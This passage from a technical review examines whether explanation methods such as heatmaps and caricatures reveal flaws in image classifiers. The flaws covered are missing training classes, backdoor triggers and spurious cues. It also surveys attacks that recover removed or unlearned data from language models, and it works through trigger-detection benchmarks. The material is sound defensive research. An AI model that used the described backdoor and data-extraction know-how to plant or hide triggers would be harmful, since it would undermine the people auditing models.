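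The blurred faces fit this explanation better. Other classes still contain straps after backpacks are removed, but no other class can make up for the loss when every human face is blurred. Model explanations should therefore differ on photographs with clear faces, and all four heatmap methods scored above 0.75. Denain and Steinhardt suggest another reason for these scores, since heatmaps are designed to mark regions and a face is a region. They compared harmonica players with random photographs, so the test doesn't show whether the heatmaps responded to faces in general or only to harmonicas. Caricatures, which should show missing features most directly, mostly failed here too. One layer reached 0.82, but another scored 0.28, well below chance, and Denain and Steinhardt found no reason for the low score.

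### Evidence from machine unlearning

Better evidence comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Researchers in this field often compare their results with a network trained from scratch without those data. Denain and Steinhardt's missing-class models were trained the same way.

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested what such networks can still tell apart. They froze all the layers except the last and trained a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the frozen features, using labelled images of every class, including the missing ones. The probe could learn to recognise a missing class only if the features carried information about it.

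| Dataset | Classes removed | Normal network, probe | Network without the classes, own output | Network without the classes, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 94% | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 10 | 94% | 0% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 of 100 | 75% | 0% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 of 100 | 76% | 0% | 61% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 of 200 | 61% | 0% | 46% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 of 200 | 66% | 0% | 30% |

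The percentages are accuracies on the removed classes. A network that never correctly labels an image as an aeroplane, for example, still has features that separate aeroplanes from everything else fairly well. On CIFAR-100, the probe did even better than on the normal network, though this may be peculiar to that one class. Accuracy falls as more classes are removed, which is expected if the features come from the remaining classes. This supports Denain and Steinhardt's explanation without relying on heatmaps or caricatures.

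Leaving classes out of the training data does change a model's features somewhat. In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without 100 of its classes and compared it with a normal one using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA calculates how similar each network's activations are for every pair of images, then measures how well the two networks' similarities agree. On the missing classes, the networks scored 86 out of 100. Two normal networks with different seeds would also score below 100, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the missing data. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the images of a missing class were more spread out and less clearly separated from similar classes.

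Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, argue that removing random classes is a weak test because similar knowledge can persist in the classes that remain. They propose removing groups of related classes instead, such as the 100 ImageNet classes closest to a dataset of birds. An audit of explanations could do the same. If shared features hide a missing spaniel class, the removal of every dog class should be much easier to detect.

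*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares normal and retrained transformers layer by layer and finds very similar early layers but larger differences in later ones. The audit averaged its caricatures over layers from several depths, which could hide a change near the output, but the caricatures from the last two of its seven layers did no better on the missing classes, with AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.66.

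### Testing each class

A simple behavioural test finds a missing class at once, without reference models. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class. A normal network with 76% accuracy labels about 38 of them correctly, while a network that was never trained on the class gets none right. Even if a normal network's accuracy on a difficult class is only 20%, its chance of getting all 50 wrong is about 1 in 70,000.

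The test works only if someone has labelled photographs of the class and thinks to use them. This is easy for ImageNet because the list of classes is public and a computer can test all 1,000. An auditor with unlabelled photographs could count predictions instead. If the network still has an output for "backpack" but never chooses it in 50,000 varied photographs, something is wrong.

Many gaps, however, do not cover a whole class. A network might have seen plenty of backpacks but none worn by children, or plenty of harmonicas but no clear view of anyone playing one. The backpack gap could leave the class's accuracy almost unchanged. The harmonica gap lowers accuracy without bringing it to zero, so the auditor has to know what accuracy is normal for harmonicas to notice it. Someone must suspect such a gap before they can collect photographs to test for it, and ideally an explanation would raise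 that suspicion.

### Detecting data that someone removed

An attacker can sometimes identify a removed class without any photographs of it. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that testing a model on images of every class would easily expose the gap, and they study what an attacker can do without such images. One of their attacks uses only the finished model. For each class, it starts with an artificial image and changes it step by step to make the model predict that class. If the class has been removed, the model's probabilities for the resulting image look different. For example, they may be spread over many labels. Another attack compares the weights of the model's final layer with those of small auxiliary models.

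Both report high success rates, and they let an auditor identify the missing class, which the heatmaps did not. But the datasets were small, with ten classes each, and most of the models tested had learned a class and then been made to forget it, which can leave traces that ordinary missing data does not.

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) shows how large that difference can be in language models. Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city. Some models learned the cities of 48 of these people and then went through unlearning, while others never learned them. The two kinds of model were almost impossible to tell apart by direct questions, as long as the unlearning had frozen the lower layers, which left the facts in place there. Linear probes and other internal measurements separated them with AUROCs between 0.65 and 1.00.

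The probability of the correct city revealed which models had unlearned the facts, even without access to their internals. In the small model GPT-2, a version that had never learned the facts gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, or about 1 in 8,000. Two versions that had unlearned them by a common method averaged −33 and −36, or less than 1 in 100 trillion. Part of that drop is general damage, since the method also lowered the probabilities for people whom no model had ever learned about. The rest is specific to the forgotten facts. There is no reason for a city to be so much less likely than the others unless training lowered its probability.

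Nobody trained the missing-class classifiers to suppress backpacks, so they resemble the language models that never learned the facts. Kaleem used those models as his standard of normal ignorance, and in GPT-2 he could not distinguish one from another with his measurements. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, also find traces in the outputs and activations of language models after unlearning. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, try to infer which items a developer removed even when the model no longer reveals them. These methods look for signs of deliberate removal, which a model trained on incomplete data from the start may not have.

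*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts deleted text from language models even after the developer has retrained from scratch without it. The attack requires outputs from both the original model and the retrained one.

### Comparing the features of two networks

An anomaly score doesn't show what is different about a model. Newer methods compare the features of two networks directly and show the auditor the images on which they disagree. In Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, the method is called RDX. It runs the same images through networks A and B and, for each image, ranks all the others from nearest to farthest according to each network's features. If image j has rank d_A from image i in network A and rank d_B in network B, the difference is

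G = tanh(γ · (d_A − d_B) / min(d_A, d_B))

where γ controls how quickly the value levels off. Suppose one pair has ranks 1 and 101, and another has 500 and 600. The ranks differ by about 100 in both cases, but dividing by the smaller rank gives 100 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second. The formula therefore emphasises pairs that one network treats as close neighbours and the other does not. RDX then looks for groups of images that are close together in A but scattered in B, and displays each group as a grid.

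In one test, the researchers removed the "spotted wing" score from a bird classifier that describes each photograph by its scores on 112 concepts. RDX showed that the altered version mixed birds with and without spotted wings, while the complete version separated them. A standard method, which finds concepts in each network separately, produced grids that looked the same for both versions and had nothing to do with wings. A grid of spotted wings is more useful to an auditor than a high anomaly score, because it suggests what to test next.

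Other methods look for features that only one network has. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) links some differences between models to visual concepts that one of them represents poorly. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a shared set of concepts for several vision models and finds some, such as lines converging in perspective, that are active only in DinoV2. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models.

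A missing training class would be a harder test for RDX than the spotted wings. The researchers deleted the spotted-wing concept from the feature vector, whereas a network trained without backpacks still learns most of the relevant features from other classes. RDX might pick up the looser grouping that Lee and colleagues saw in their plots, but only if the images include enough backpacks to form a group. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared large vision models on images from two to four easily confused classes at a time, so an auditor who followed their procedure would still have to decide which classes to look at.

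## Do explanations flag the images that carry a trigger?

Someone who uses a classifier wants to know which incoming images make it misbehave. Denain and Steinhardt tested whether explanations flag these images, using the same method as for the missing classes. Each model had 40 normal and 40 abnormal images, and each image received its own anomaly score. For a backdoored model, the abnormal images are the ones with the trigger.

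If the scores were unrelated to the trigger, about one test in eight would still give a value outside the 0.4 to 0.6 range that Denain and Steinhardt treat as chance. A single value of 0.62 is therefore weak evidence that the scores are related to the trigger, while 0.94 is far higher than chance would produce.

### Two versions with opposite results

The published answer for backdoors changed completely between June 2022 and May 2023.

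| AUROC on backdoored models | June 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Four heatmap methods | between 0.40 and 0.70 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Caricatures, most layers | between 0.40 and 0.70 | still weak |
| Caricatures, one late layer | between 0.40 and 0.70 | 0.69 to 0.93 |

In their 2022 abstract, Denain and Steinhardt wrote that the methods "generally fail to distinguish the inputs that induce anomalous behavior", and gave images with a backdoor trigger as their example. In the 2023 abstract, they wrote that the methods "often fail to recognize" such inputs, and changed the example to images with a spurious cue. Both versions have the same title and the 2022 abstract is still online, so readers can easily find the old claim without learning that it has been replaced.

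The two versions of the main results table differ only in the backdoor columns. The results for missing classes, blurred faces and spurious cues are identical, which suggests that the problem was specific to the backdoor test. A fault in the anomaly score or in one of the explanation methods would probably have changed the other columns too.

The correction also changed how the study relates to earlier work. In 2022, its negative result seemed to agree with Lin and colleagues' finding that many heatmaps mark the trigger poorly. The 2023 version introduces the comparison with "Unlike us". Both findings can be true, because flagging an image that carries a trigger is a different task from highlighting the trigger within it.

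### What the data archives show

The released data give a clue to what went wrong. Denain and Steinhardt published an archive with three files, which hold the model weights, the test images and the results, and later released a second version. For each file, the repository lists a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the code, so two files with the same checksum are almost certainly identical.

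| File | First version | Second version | Same checksum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 3.4 GB | 3.4 GB | Yes |
| Test images | 98.4 MB | 98.0 MB | No |
| Results | 40.7 GB | 39.9 GB | No |

The reversal cannot come from retraining the backdoored models, because their weights did not change. The images were different, which would change the explanations and their scores. The most likely cause is therefore that the first set of trigger images was faulty. The trigger might have been missing, in the wrong place, or distorted by resizing. The test would then have compared two groups of nearly ordinary photographs, which would typically give AUROCs not far from 0.5.

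This is an inference, as Denain and Steinhardt give no reason for the change, and the dates may contradict it. Both archive records have a publication date of 24 June 2022, three days before the first version of the paper appeared. The second record may have kept the date of the first, but if the replacement did happen that early, it has nothing to do with the 2023 correction. Recalculating the AUROCs from the anomaly scores in both archives would probably settle the matter by showing which version of the paper each set belongs to.

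Before comparing explanations, the experimenter can catch faulty trigger images, whatever the cause, by running the stamped photographs through the backdoored model and counting how many receive the target label. If the yellow-square classifier still labels the harvester correctly, the backdoor is not active, and there is no abnormal behaviour for a heatmap to reveal.

### Would the predicted labels do as well?

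The corrected scores are close to perfect, but this may be due in large part to the models predicting different classes. Each heatmap explains its own model's prediction, so for the stamped harvester, the suspect's heatmap explains "tench" while the reference models' heatmaps explain "harvester". Heatmaps for two different classes should be expected to differ.

An auditor could notice the same disagreement by reading the labels. The crudest version of such a test flags an image whenever the suspect's label differs from the one that most reference models choose. For a yes-or-no flag of this kind,

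AUROC = (1 + share of stamped images flagged − share of clean images flagged) / 2

Suppose the backdoor works on 99% of stamped photographs, and the suspect model's label differs from the majority label on 15% of clean ones because many ImageNet classes are easy to confuse. Flagging every disagreement then gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.99 − 0.15) / 2 = 0.92 without using a heatmap.

A finer version would use the probability that the reference models give to the suspect's label. If the suspect labels a harvester "thresher", the references may also give "thresher" a fairly high probability, so the image looks only slightly suspicious. If the suspect labels it "tench", nearly every reference will give that label a tiny probability. This version should separate the two groups better than the yes-or-no flag, and it might match the heatmaps. Denain and Steinhardt report no baseline based on labels,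 so their results do not show how much the heatmaps add.

The reference models also make the task somewhat artificial. An auditor who has twelve normal networks trained for the same job has little need to flag the suspect network's bad inputs, because those twelve could classify the images instead. A heatmap would help this auditor most by hinting at where the trigger is, but AUROC does not measure how well it does so.

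### Why a missing class escapes

Disagreement about labels cannot fully explain why the heatmaps of the stamped photographs looked abnormal. The same disagreement occurs on the backpacks, which come from a missing class, and the heatmaps mostly failed to flag those images.

This may depend on where in the image the evidence for each label lies. On the stamped harvester image, the reference models rely on wheels and machinery in the middle, while the suspect model relies on different pixels, those of a yellow square in the corner. In a photograph of a backpack, by contrast, the evidence for both "backpack" and "purse" is the same bag.

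*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) supports the second half of this account, although it addresses a different question. Williamson and colleagues tested whether a network's heatmap for an image changes when it is drawn for a different class. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept the ones that the network classified correctly. For each, they drew one heatmap for the network's most likely class and another for its second most likely, then measured how many of the top 5% of pixels the two maps shared. Two unrelated maps would share about 5% of these pixels. Under the researchers' lenient standard, a method passes if the typical overlap is significantly below 50%.

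Grad-CAM failed the one-sided test on ResNet-50, the architecture in Denain and Steinhardt's audit. The p-value was 1, so the overlaps differed strongly in the opposite direction from the one tested. A network's first two guesses are often similar things, such as two breeds of dog, and both depend on the same part of the picture. The same happens across two networks when one is missing a class, because its best guess is then something like the other's second guess.

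However, the overlap depends on the network and the layer. On another architecture, DenseNet-201, Grad-CAM passed easily when Williamson and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer, but failed when they applied it to a normalisation layer slightly closer to the output. The failure on backpacks might therefore be partly due to the layer the audit used for its heatmaps.

Williamson and colleagues also propose a remedy that could be useful here. Their method starts from the gradient γ of the chosen class with respect to the layer's activations, and takes the average gradient γ̄ of the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. It then removes the part that the two have in common:

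γ⊥ = γ − (⟨γ, γ̄⟩ / ‖γ̄‖²) γ̄

If γ is (3, 1) and γ̄ is (2, 0), the inner product is 6 and ‖γ̄‖² is 4, so the formula subtracts 1.5 · (2, 0) and leaves (0, 1). The rest of the calculation resembles Grad-CAM. For "purse", the map would keep whatever distinguishes a purse from other bags and drop the features that all bags share. On ResNet-50, this method met the standard that Grad-CAM missed. Williamson and colleagues tested only ordinary pretrained networks, so we don't know whether such maps would also flag backpacks for a network that has never seen one.

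If heatmaps flag triggered images because the trigger moves the evidence to a different place, they should do worse when the trigger doesn't move it. One test would be to stamp the yellow square on the harvester's cab instead of in the empty corner. Another would be to spread a faint pattern over the whole photograph, so that there are no particular pixels for the evidence to move to. An AUROC that stayed near 1 in both cases would count against this explanation.

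Denain and Steinhardt explain the result for blurred faces by saying that heatmaps are suited to marking regions. That would also apply to a trigger patch. But the heatmaps had trouble with images containing spurious cues, which can also occupy a region. Being local may help a feature show up in a heatmap, but it does not seem to be enough.

### The puzzle of guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation separated the trigger images perfectly. This is hard to explain by the labels, because the method's maps barely depend on them. Selvaraju and colleagues had already seen this weak dependence in images of cats and dogs. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed it for a photograph of a tabby cat and a trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network. When they replaced the most likely class with randomly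 chosen ones, the plain gradient map changed greatly, but the guided map stayed almost the same.

Nie and colleagues also explain why this happens for a small network with one convolutional layer and random weights. A filter is active on an image patch only if its weights have a positive inner product with the patch, meaning the two point roughly the same way. The average of many active random filters therefore points in the direction of the patch.

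The plain gradient multiplies each active filter by its weight for the chosen class. Half of these weights are negative, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative ones. What remains is an average of active filters with positive weights, which looks like the original patch whichever class one asks about. With enough filters, the map for any class k is approximately the input image:

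map for class k ≈ x

The proof covers networks with random weights. Trained networks are more complicated, but the experiment with the tabby cat shows the same insensitivity. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) suggests that the problem is common. It compares seven kinds of heatmap for several target classes on one image. Most gave similar maps for every class. The exceptions were the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image.

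So the guided maps of the suspect and reference models should be similar even though one network predicts "tench" and the others predict "harvester". The perfect separation must then come from another difference between the networks. A plausible source is the neurons Gu and colleagues found that were active only when the trigger was present. On a stamped photograph, a backdoored network has strongly active neurons at the position of the yellow square. Normal networks have no such neurons, so their maps should show the square as faintly as any other bright patch.

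The simpler explanation could still be right because the anomaly score divides by the distance between the reference models' own maps. If guided maps of normal networks are nearly identical, that distance is small, and even a slight change caused by a different label could produce a high score. For example, if the references' guided maps are 0.05 apart on average, a suspect map that is 0.10 away from them gets a score of 2.0, although the difference would be hard to see.

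But a change of label alone did not reliably raise guided backpropagation's scores. For the missing classes, the labels also differ and the score divides by the same kind of distance, yet the method reached only 0.43 to 0.69.

A more direct test would compute every network's heatmap for the same class, "harvester", even for the network that predicts "tench". If the stamped photographs still stood out, the heatmaps would be showing a difference in how the networks process the image that the predicted labels alone cannot show.

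Caricatures offer a similar check because they do not depend on a choice of class. One late layer reached 0.69 to 0.93 on trigger images, so at least some of the signal is available without testing different labels. However, this layer is close to the output, and its activations already reflect much of the network's eventual prediction. In earlier layers, a small square affects only a few positions, and the caricature of the whole photograph may hardly change.

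### Flagging triggers without reference models

Most users do not have twelve reference models. *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) is designed to flag trigger images using only the suspect network and a small set of clean images. It also uses integrated gradients, but it compares a new image's heatmap with the same network's heatmaps for clean images, so it cannot check whether another network would label the image differently.

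The method works in two steps. Before checking new images, it fits a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a set of examples, to the heatmaps of clean images. The first step calculates a new image's heatmap for the label the network gave it, and passes the heatmap if it falls inside the boundary. Otherwise, the second step tests whether the highlighted pixels control the label.

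That step keeps every pixel whose score is more than two standard deviations above the map's mean. If the mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation 0.004, it keeps pixels that score above 0.009. It copies these pixels onto 100 randomly chosen clean images that the network does not already assign to the suspected class, and counts how many the network then assigns to that class. By default, the method reports a trigger if at least half of them change. A yellow square cut out of the stamped harvester should make the network classify nearly all of the 100 images as "tench". The wheels of an unusual but clean harvester might also produce an odd heatmap, but pasting them onto a picture of a dog should rarely make the network classify it as a harvester.

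Kiourti and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 over a range of datasets and triggers. This is close to the corrected figures from Denain and Steinhardt's audit, although the method uses no reference models. The result also makes it less likely that the audit's figures come only from comparing explanations of different classes. However, the AUROC measures the whole procedure, and the second step tests the model's behaviour. It copies pixels chosen using the heatmap and takes a change in the labels as evidence of a trigger. Some of the accuracy may come from this test correcting false alarms from the heatmaps.

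Kiourti and colleagues intend the boundary to be strict enough to catch triggers, even though it will also flag many clean images, because a clean image may have high scores in the same area where a trigger would appear. The copying step then has to clear the clean images by pasting the high-scoring area into other images and checking whether their labels change. This test can wrongly flag a clean image, since some ordinary features also change labels. A dog's face pasted into the middle of 100 photographs might make the model label quite a few of them "dog".

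Kiourti and colleagues' triggers include Instagram-style photo filters and smooth patterns that cover the whole image. These triggers have no small group of pixels to copy, so the method also uses integrated gradients to score activations in the network's intermediate layers, and copies the high-scoring activations instead of pixels. The researchers credit these layers with making the more complex triggers detectable. This fits the idea that pixel heatmaps work best when the trigger makes the network rely on a different part of the image.

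### Images with a spurious cue

In the 2023 abstract, spurious cues replaced triggers as the main example of failure. The clearest case is the model whose training images all contained the cue. Integrated gradients had an AUROC of 0.42 on this model, which is within the range of chance. Another version of the distance measure gave 0.35, which would mean that images with the cue tended to look more normal than images without it.

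Integrated gradients had detected all four spurious-cue models from ordinary photographs, and the reason it could do so may also explain the low AUROC. A network that always had the cue available during training was never trained to classify photographs without it. It is therefore less accurate on clean images, and its heatmaps on them, including the 40 "normal" images used here, already differ from the reference models'.

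The AUROC compares the model's anomaly scores on the two groups of images only with each other, not with a normal network's scores. Suppose the model's scores range from 1.4 to 1.8 both with and without the cue, while a normal network scores about 1.0 on the same images. The AUROC would be about 0.5, even though all 80 heatmaps are clearly unusual. It would fall below 0.5 if the model's heatmaps were more erratic without the cue than with it.

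Labels may also matter here, because a trigger points to the attacker's class whatever the photograph shows, and the suspect image and the references therefore get different labels. A spurious cue can point to the correct class, in which case the suspect and the references get the same label for different reasons. Comparing labels would then find nothing, and only the position of the evidence, which a heatmap shows, could reveal the problem.

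A fairer test would take images with the cue and compare the model's scores on them with those of a normal network outside the reference set. If the model's scores were clearly higher, the cue would have affected its heatmaps, and the low AUROC would reflect the choice of comparison images. This explanation for a low AUROC is weaker for a model that saw some training images without the cue. Such a model had to learn to classify ordinary photographs, so its heatmaps on them should be closer to normal, and images with the cue would be more likely to stand out.

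## Do heatmaps highlight the trigger within an image?

Heatmaps identified stamped photographs almost perfectly in Denain and Steinhardt's audit, but an auditor also wants to know which part of the image activated the backdoor. Researchers can test whether a heatmap highlights that part because they placed the trigger themselves and know where it is.

### Overlap and restoration

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 networks, twelve each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet. Half of the networks had one target class, and their trigger was a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The others had eight target classes, each with its own trigger that differed from the rest in colour, shape or texture. In half of all 36 networks the trigger was always in the bottom right corner, and in the rest its position was random.

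They then used seven methods to draw heatmaps for stamped versions of ImageNet photographs: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and feature ablation. Feature ablation divides the image into a fixed grid of blocks and records how the output changes when it alters each block.

To score a heatmap, the researchers drew a rectangle around its brightest area and calculated two main measures. The first is overlap (intersection over union), the area shared by the rectangle and the trigger divided by the total area they cover together. The second is what they call the recovering rate, or more plainly, restoration. They copied the original photograph's pixels back into the rectangle and counted how often the network then gave the correct label.

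Overlap can be low even when restoring the highlighted region recovers the image. Suppose a 20×20-pixel trigger lies inside a 50×50-pixel rectangle. The overlap is only 400 / 2,500 = 0.16, but restoring the rectangle removes the whole trigger. On ResNet-50 with a 20-pixel corner trigger, Grad-CAM had an overlap of 0.16, and 100% of images recovered. On VGG-16 with a 40-pixel corner trigger, the overlap was similar, 0.17, but only 13% of images recovered. Lin and colleagues explain that the highlighted region covers the entire trigger on ResNet-50 but is a small patch inside the trigger on VGG-16. Overlap alone therefore can't distinguish a rectangle that is far too large from one that is far too small.

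Averaging their figures over all 36 networks gives two quite different rankings:

| Method | Overlap | Images restored |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 70% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 68% |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 76% |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 72% |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 77% |
| LIME | 0.39 | 89% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 64% |

Lin and colleagues concluded that only LIME highlights the whole trigger and that the other six methods fail to do so. The restoration figures support this, but LIME ranks sixth of the seven methods on overlap. The other methods also did very well in some cases. For example, Guided Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, with a 40-pixel corner trigger, had an overlap of 0.80 and restored 98% of the images. This result is a failure only if a method has to cover every pixel of the trigger to succeed.

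Restoration has its own weakness, because a rectangle around the entire photograph would restore every image that the network labels correctly when clean. A third measure in the study, the share of pixels that still differ from the original after restoration, has the same weakness.

Trigger size also affects restoration more than overlap. Across the seven methods and the 18 networks with a single target, average restoration falls from 79% for 20-pixel triggers to 69% for 40-pixel and 62% for 60-pixel ones, while average overlap barely changes (0.42, 0.44 and 0.41). A rectangle that misses half the trigger leaves 200 pixels of the smallest square in place but 1,800 of the largest, and those 1,800 may be enough to keep the backdoor working. For large triggers on VGG-16, the plain gradient was bright only around the square's edges.

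### An edge detector as the baseline

An average overlap of 0.44 is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless heatmap would score. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector, a simple algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network.

The triggers were small pictures, such as a smiley emoji or a strawberry, pasted at a random position. Each was 64 pixels wide and covered about 8% of the image. The researchers blurred the borders of the patches so that the networks would not learn to react to a sharp outline. They ran every method on 100 images with a patch, for a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and calculated the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each heatmap and a mask marking the patch's true location. A perfect heatmap scores 1, and an unrelated one scores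 about 0.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The remaining ten, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did not. The auditor in this test already has the stamped image, so a method that does no better than an edge detector adds very little.

The results may be poor because some heatmaps are largely edge maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the heatmap changed. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a heatmap stays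 the same after either change, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. The result for integrated gradients depended on how one looked at the maps. The signs of the scores were scrambled as soon as the top layers became random, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible, so a person could easily mistake the map for a real explanation.

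Adebayo and colleagues show where the edges come from in a very small network. It applies one filter of 3 by 3 weights across a grey image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds everything up. The gradient at a pixel is then

gradient = Σ over the nine nearby neurons of a · w

where a is 1 if a neuron is active and 0 if it isn't, and w is the filter weight that connects the pixel to that neuron. In a plain stretch of sky, the nearby neurons are all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels get the same value. Where the sky meets a roof, some are active and others are not, and the value changes. The roof's outline appears in the map whatever the weights happen to be. Integrated gradients have a further reason to resemble the photograph, because the formula multiplies the gradients by the pixel values.

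*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the first check to a newer architecture, a transformer called HiT. It reports low similarity between HiT's heatmaps before and after randomisation, which suggests that the heatmaps depend on what the model learned. The paper does not test whether they highlight a trigger.

Guided backpropagation fails the sanity checks but has the second-best overlap in Lin and colleagues' test. These results can be compatible, because a map can follow the edges of the whole picture and still be brightest where a backdoored network has strongly active trigger neurons. The check with random weights can't detect this, because randomising the weights destroys those neurons in one of the two networks. The triggers also differ between studies. A plain grey square has a hard outline, which a method sensitive to edges will pick up easily, whereas Casper and colleagues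 blurred their triggers.

The results for occlusion are harder to reconcile. Lin and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 with 60-pixel triggers at random positions, which is close to the set-up in which it did best for Casper and colleagues. It had the worst figures of all seven methods, with an overlap of 0.11 and 15% of images restored. Lin and colleagues used default settings, and the sliding window may have been too small for the trigger. Turning a coarse map into a rectangle may also have discarded information that a pixel-by-pixel correlation keeps. Scoring the same occlusion maps with both measures would show how much of the conflict comes from the measures.

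### Does the network use the whole trigger?

These scores are all based on the assumption that a correct heatmap covers the entire trigger, but a network may need only part of it. Suppose it recognises the smiley emoji by one eye, which fills a 10-by-10-pixel square. A heatmap that marks exactly those 100 pixels would be a perfect explanation, but its correlation with the mask of the 64-by-64-pixel patch would be only about 0.15.

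*AttributionLab* (2023) uses a synthetic dataset to demonstrate the problem. Objects in the centre and at the edge of each image were both meant to determine the label, but a network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A benchmark that required heatmaps to mark the central objects as well would have penalised heatmaps that accurately showed what the network used.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, designed their test so that a network had to use a planted feature to predict the labels accurately, though it could rely on any part of that feature. They took photographs of two similar bird species and relabeled each by coin toss, so that nothing in the original picture predicted the new label. They then altered every image with the positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring one region.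 A network that ignores the alteration will be right half of the time on average, so one that is right more than 95% of the time must be relying almost entirely on the altered region.

The score is the share of a heatmap's total that falls inside that region:

share = Σ |s| over pixels in the region / Σ |s| over all pixels

where s is a pixel's attribution. For a nearly perfect network it should be close to 100%. A map of random scores would give a share equal to the region's size. The best of the five methods tested was SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution over many combinations of the other features. It put 69% of the total inside the region when the region covered 40% of the image. That is well above the random 40%, but almost a third of the importance still went to pixels that the network had little reason to use.

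In ordinary backdoor experiments, a heatmap that marks more than the trigger may still be correct. In the stamped harvester photograph, for example, the wheels may lower the logit for "tench", so a map that also marks the wheels could be describing real evidence against the label. This test rules out that explanation because it assigns labels at random, so the bird's wings are evidence for neither label.

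The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at marking the empty place where one was missing, even though a missing watermark was the only sign of the negative label. This matters little when an auditor has an image containing the trigger, but it matters more for spurious cues, because a model may base its decision on a cue's absence.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before examining a real model, developers train one that is certain to use a known feature and check whether their explanation method highlights it. An auditor looking for patch triggers could do the same by planting a few backdoors with patches of different sizes.

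### Restoring a fixed number of pixels

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for a fair test: it should leave the model unchanged, avoid feeding it images unlike its training data, have a known correct answer, and use a score that responds to small changes in the heatmap. Their revised text describes BackX, a benchmark built to meet these conditions. Yang and colleagues object that Lin and colleagues could not guarantee that the trigger alone had changed the prediction, and that comparing whole regions is too crude.

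BackX keeps the idea of restoration but drops the rectangle. It ranks the pixels by their scores and copies the clean values of the top k% into the stamped photograph:

restored image = stamped image · (1 − S) + clean image · S

where S is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 for the others. The benchmark repeats this for many values of k and records how often the backdoor still works. Every method gets the same number of pixels at each step, so a method can no longer gain by marking half of the photograph. If the trigger covers 1% of the image and k is also 1%, the share of the trigger that a method finds equals the share of its chosen pixels that lie on the trigger.

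The researchers also check whether restoring the pixels both lowers the score for the attacker's class and raises the score for the true one. They check both because some attribution methods search for small changes that make a network misclassify an image, and these methods could find pixels that lower the score for "tench" without being part of the trigger. All nine methods were better at lowering the score for the attacker's class than at raising the score for the true one.

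### Logits or probabilities?

The quality of a heatmap also depends on which output it explains. Yang and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and a related method did better when they explained the softmax probability, while integrated gradients and its variants did better with the logit. Results varied for the plain gradient and similar methods. The gap narrowed as the number of classes grew.

The softmax formula helps to explain why the choice matters. If g is the gradient of a class's logit and p its probability, the gradient of the probability for class c is

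p_c · (g_c − Σ over all classes k of p_k · g_k)

With two classes, this equals p_c · (1 − p_c) · (g_c − g_other). If the network is 99% sure of "tench" and gives the remaining 1% to "harvester", the result is 0.0099 times the difference between the two gradients. Rescaling the map for display removes this tiny factor. The map then shows the features that favour "tench" over "harvester", without those that support both. Grad-CAM's coarse maps may need that contrast. A probability that levels off near 1 is a disadvantage for integrated gradients, because most of the path then contributes almost nothing.

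The plain gradient and related methods consistently found triggers better when the researchers used the absolute value of each score. A comparison that gives every method the same settings can therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

### Do visible triggers produce better heatmaps?

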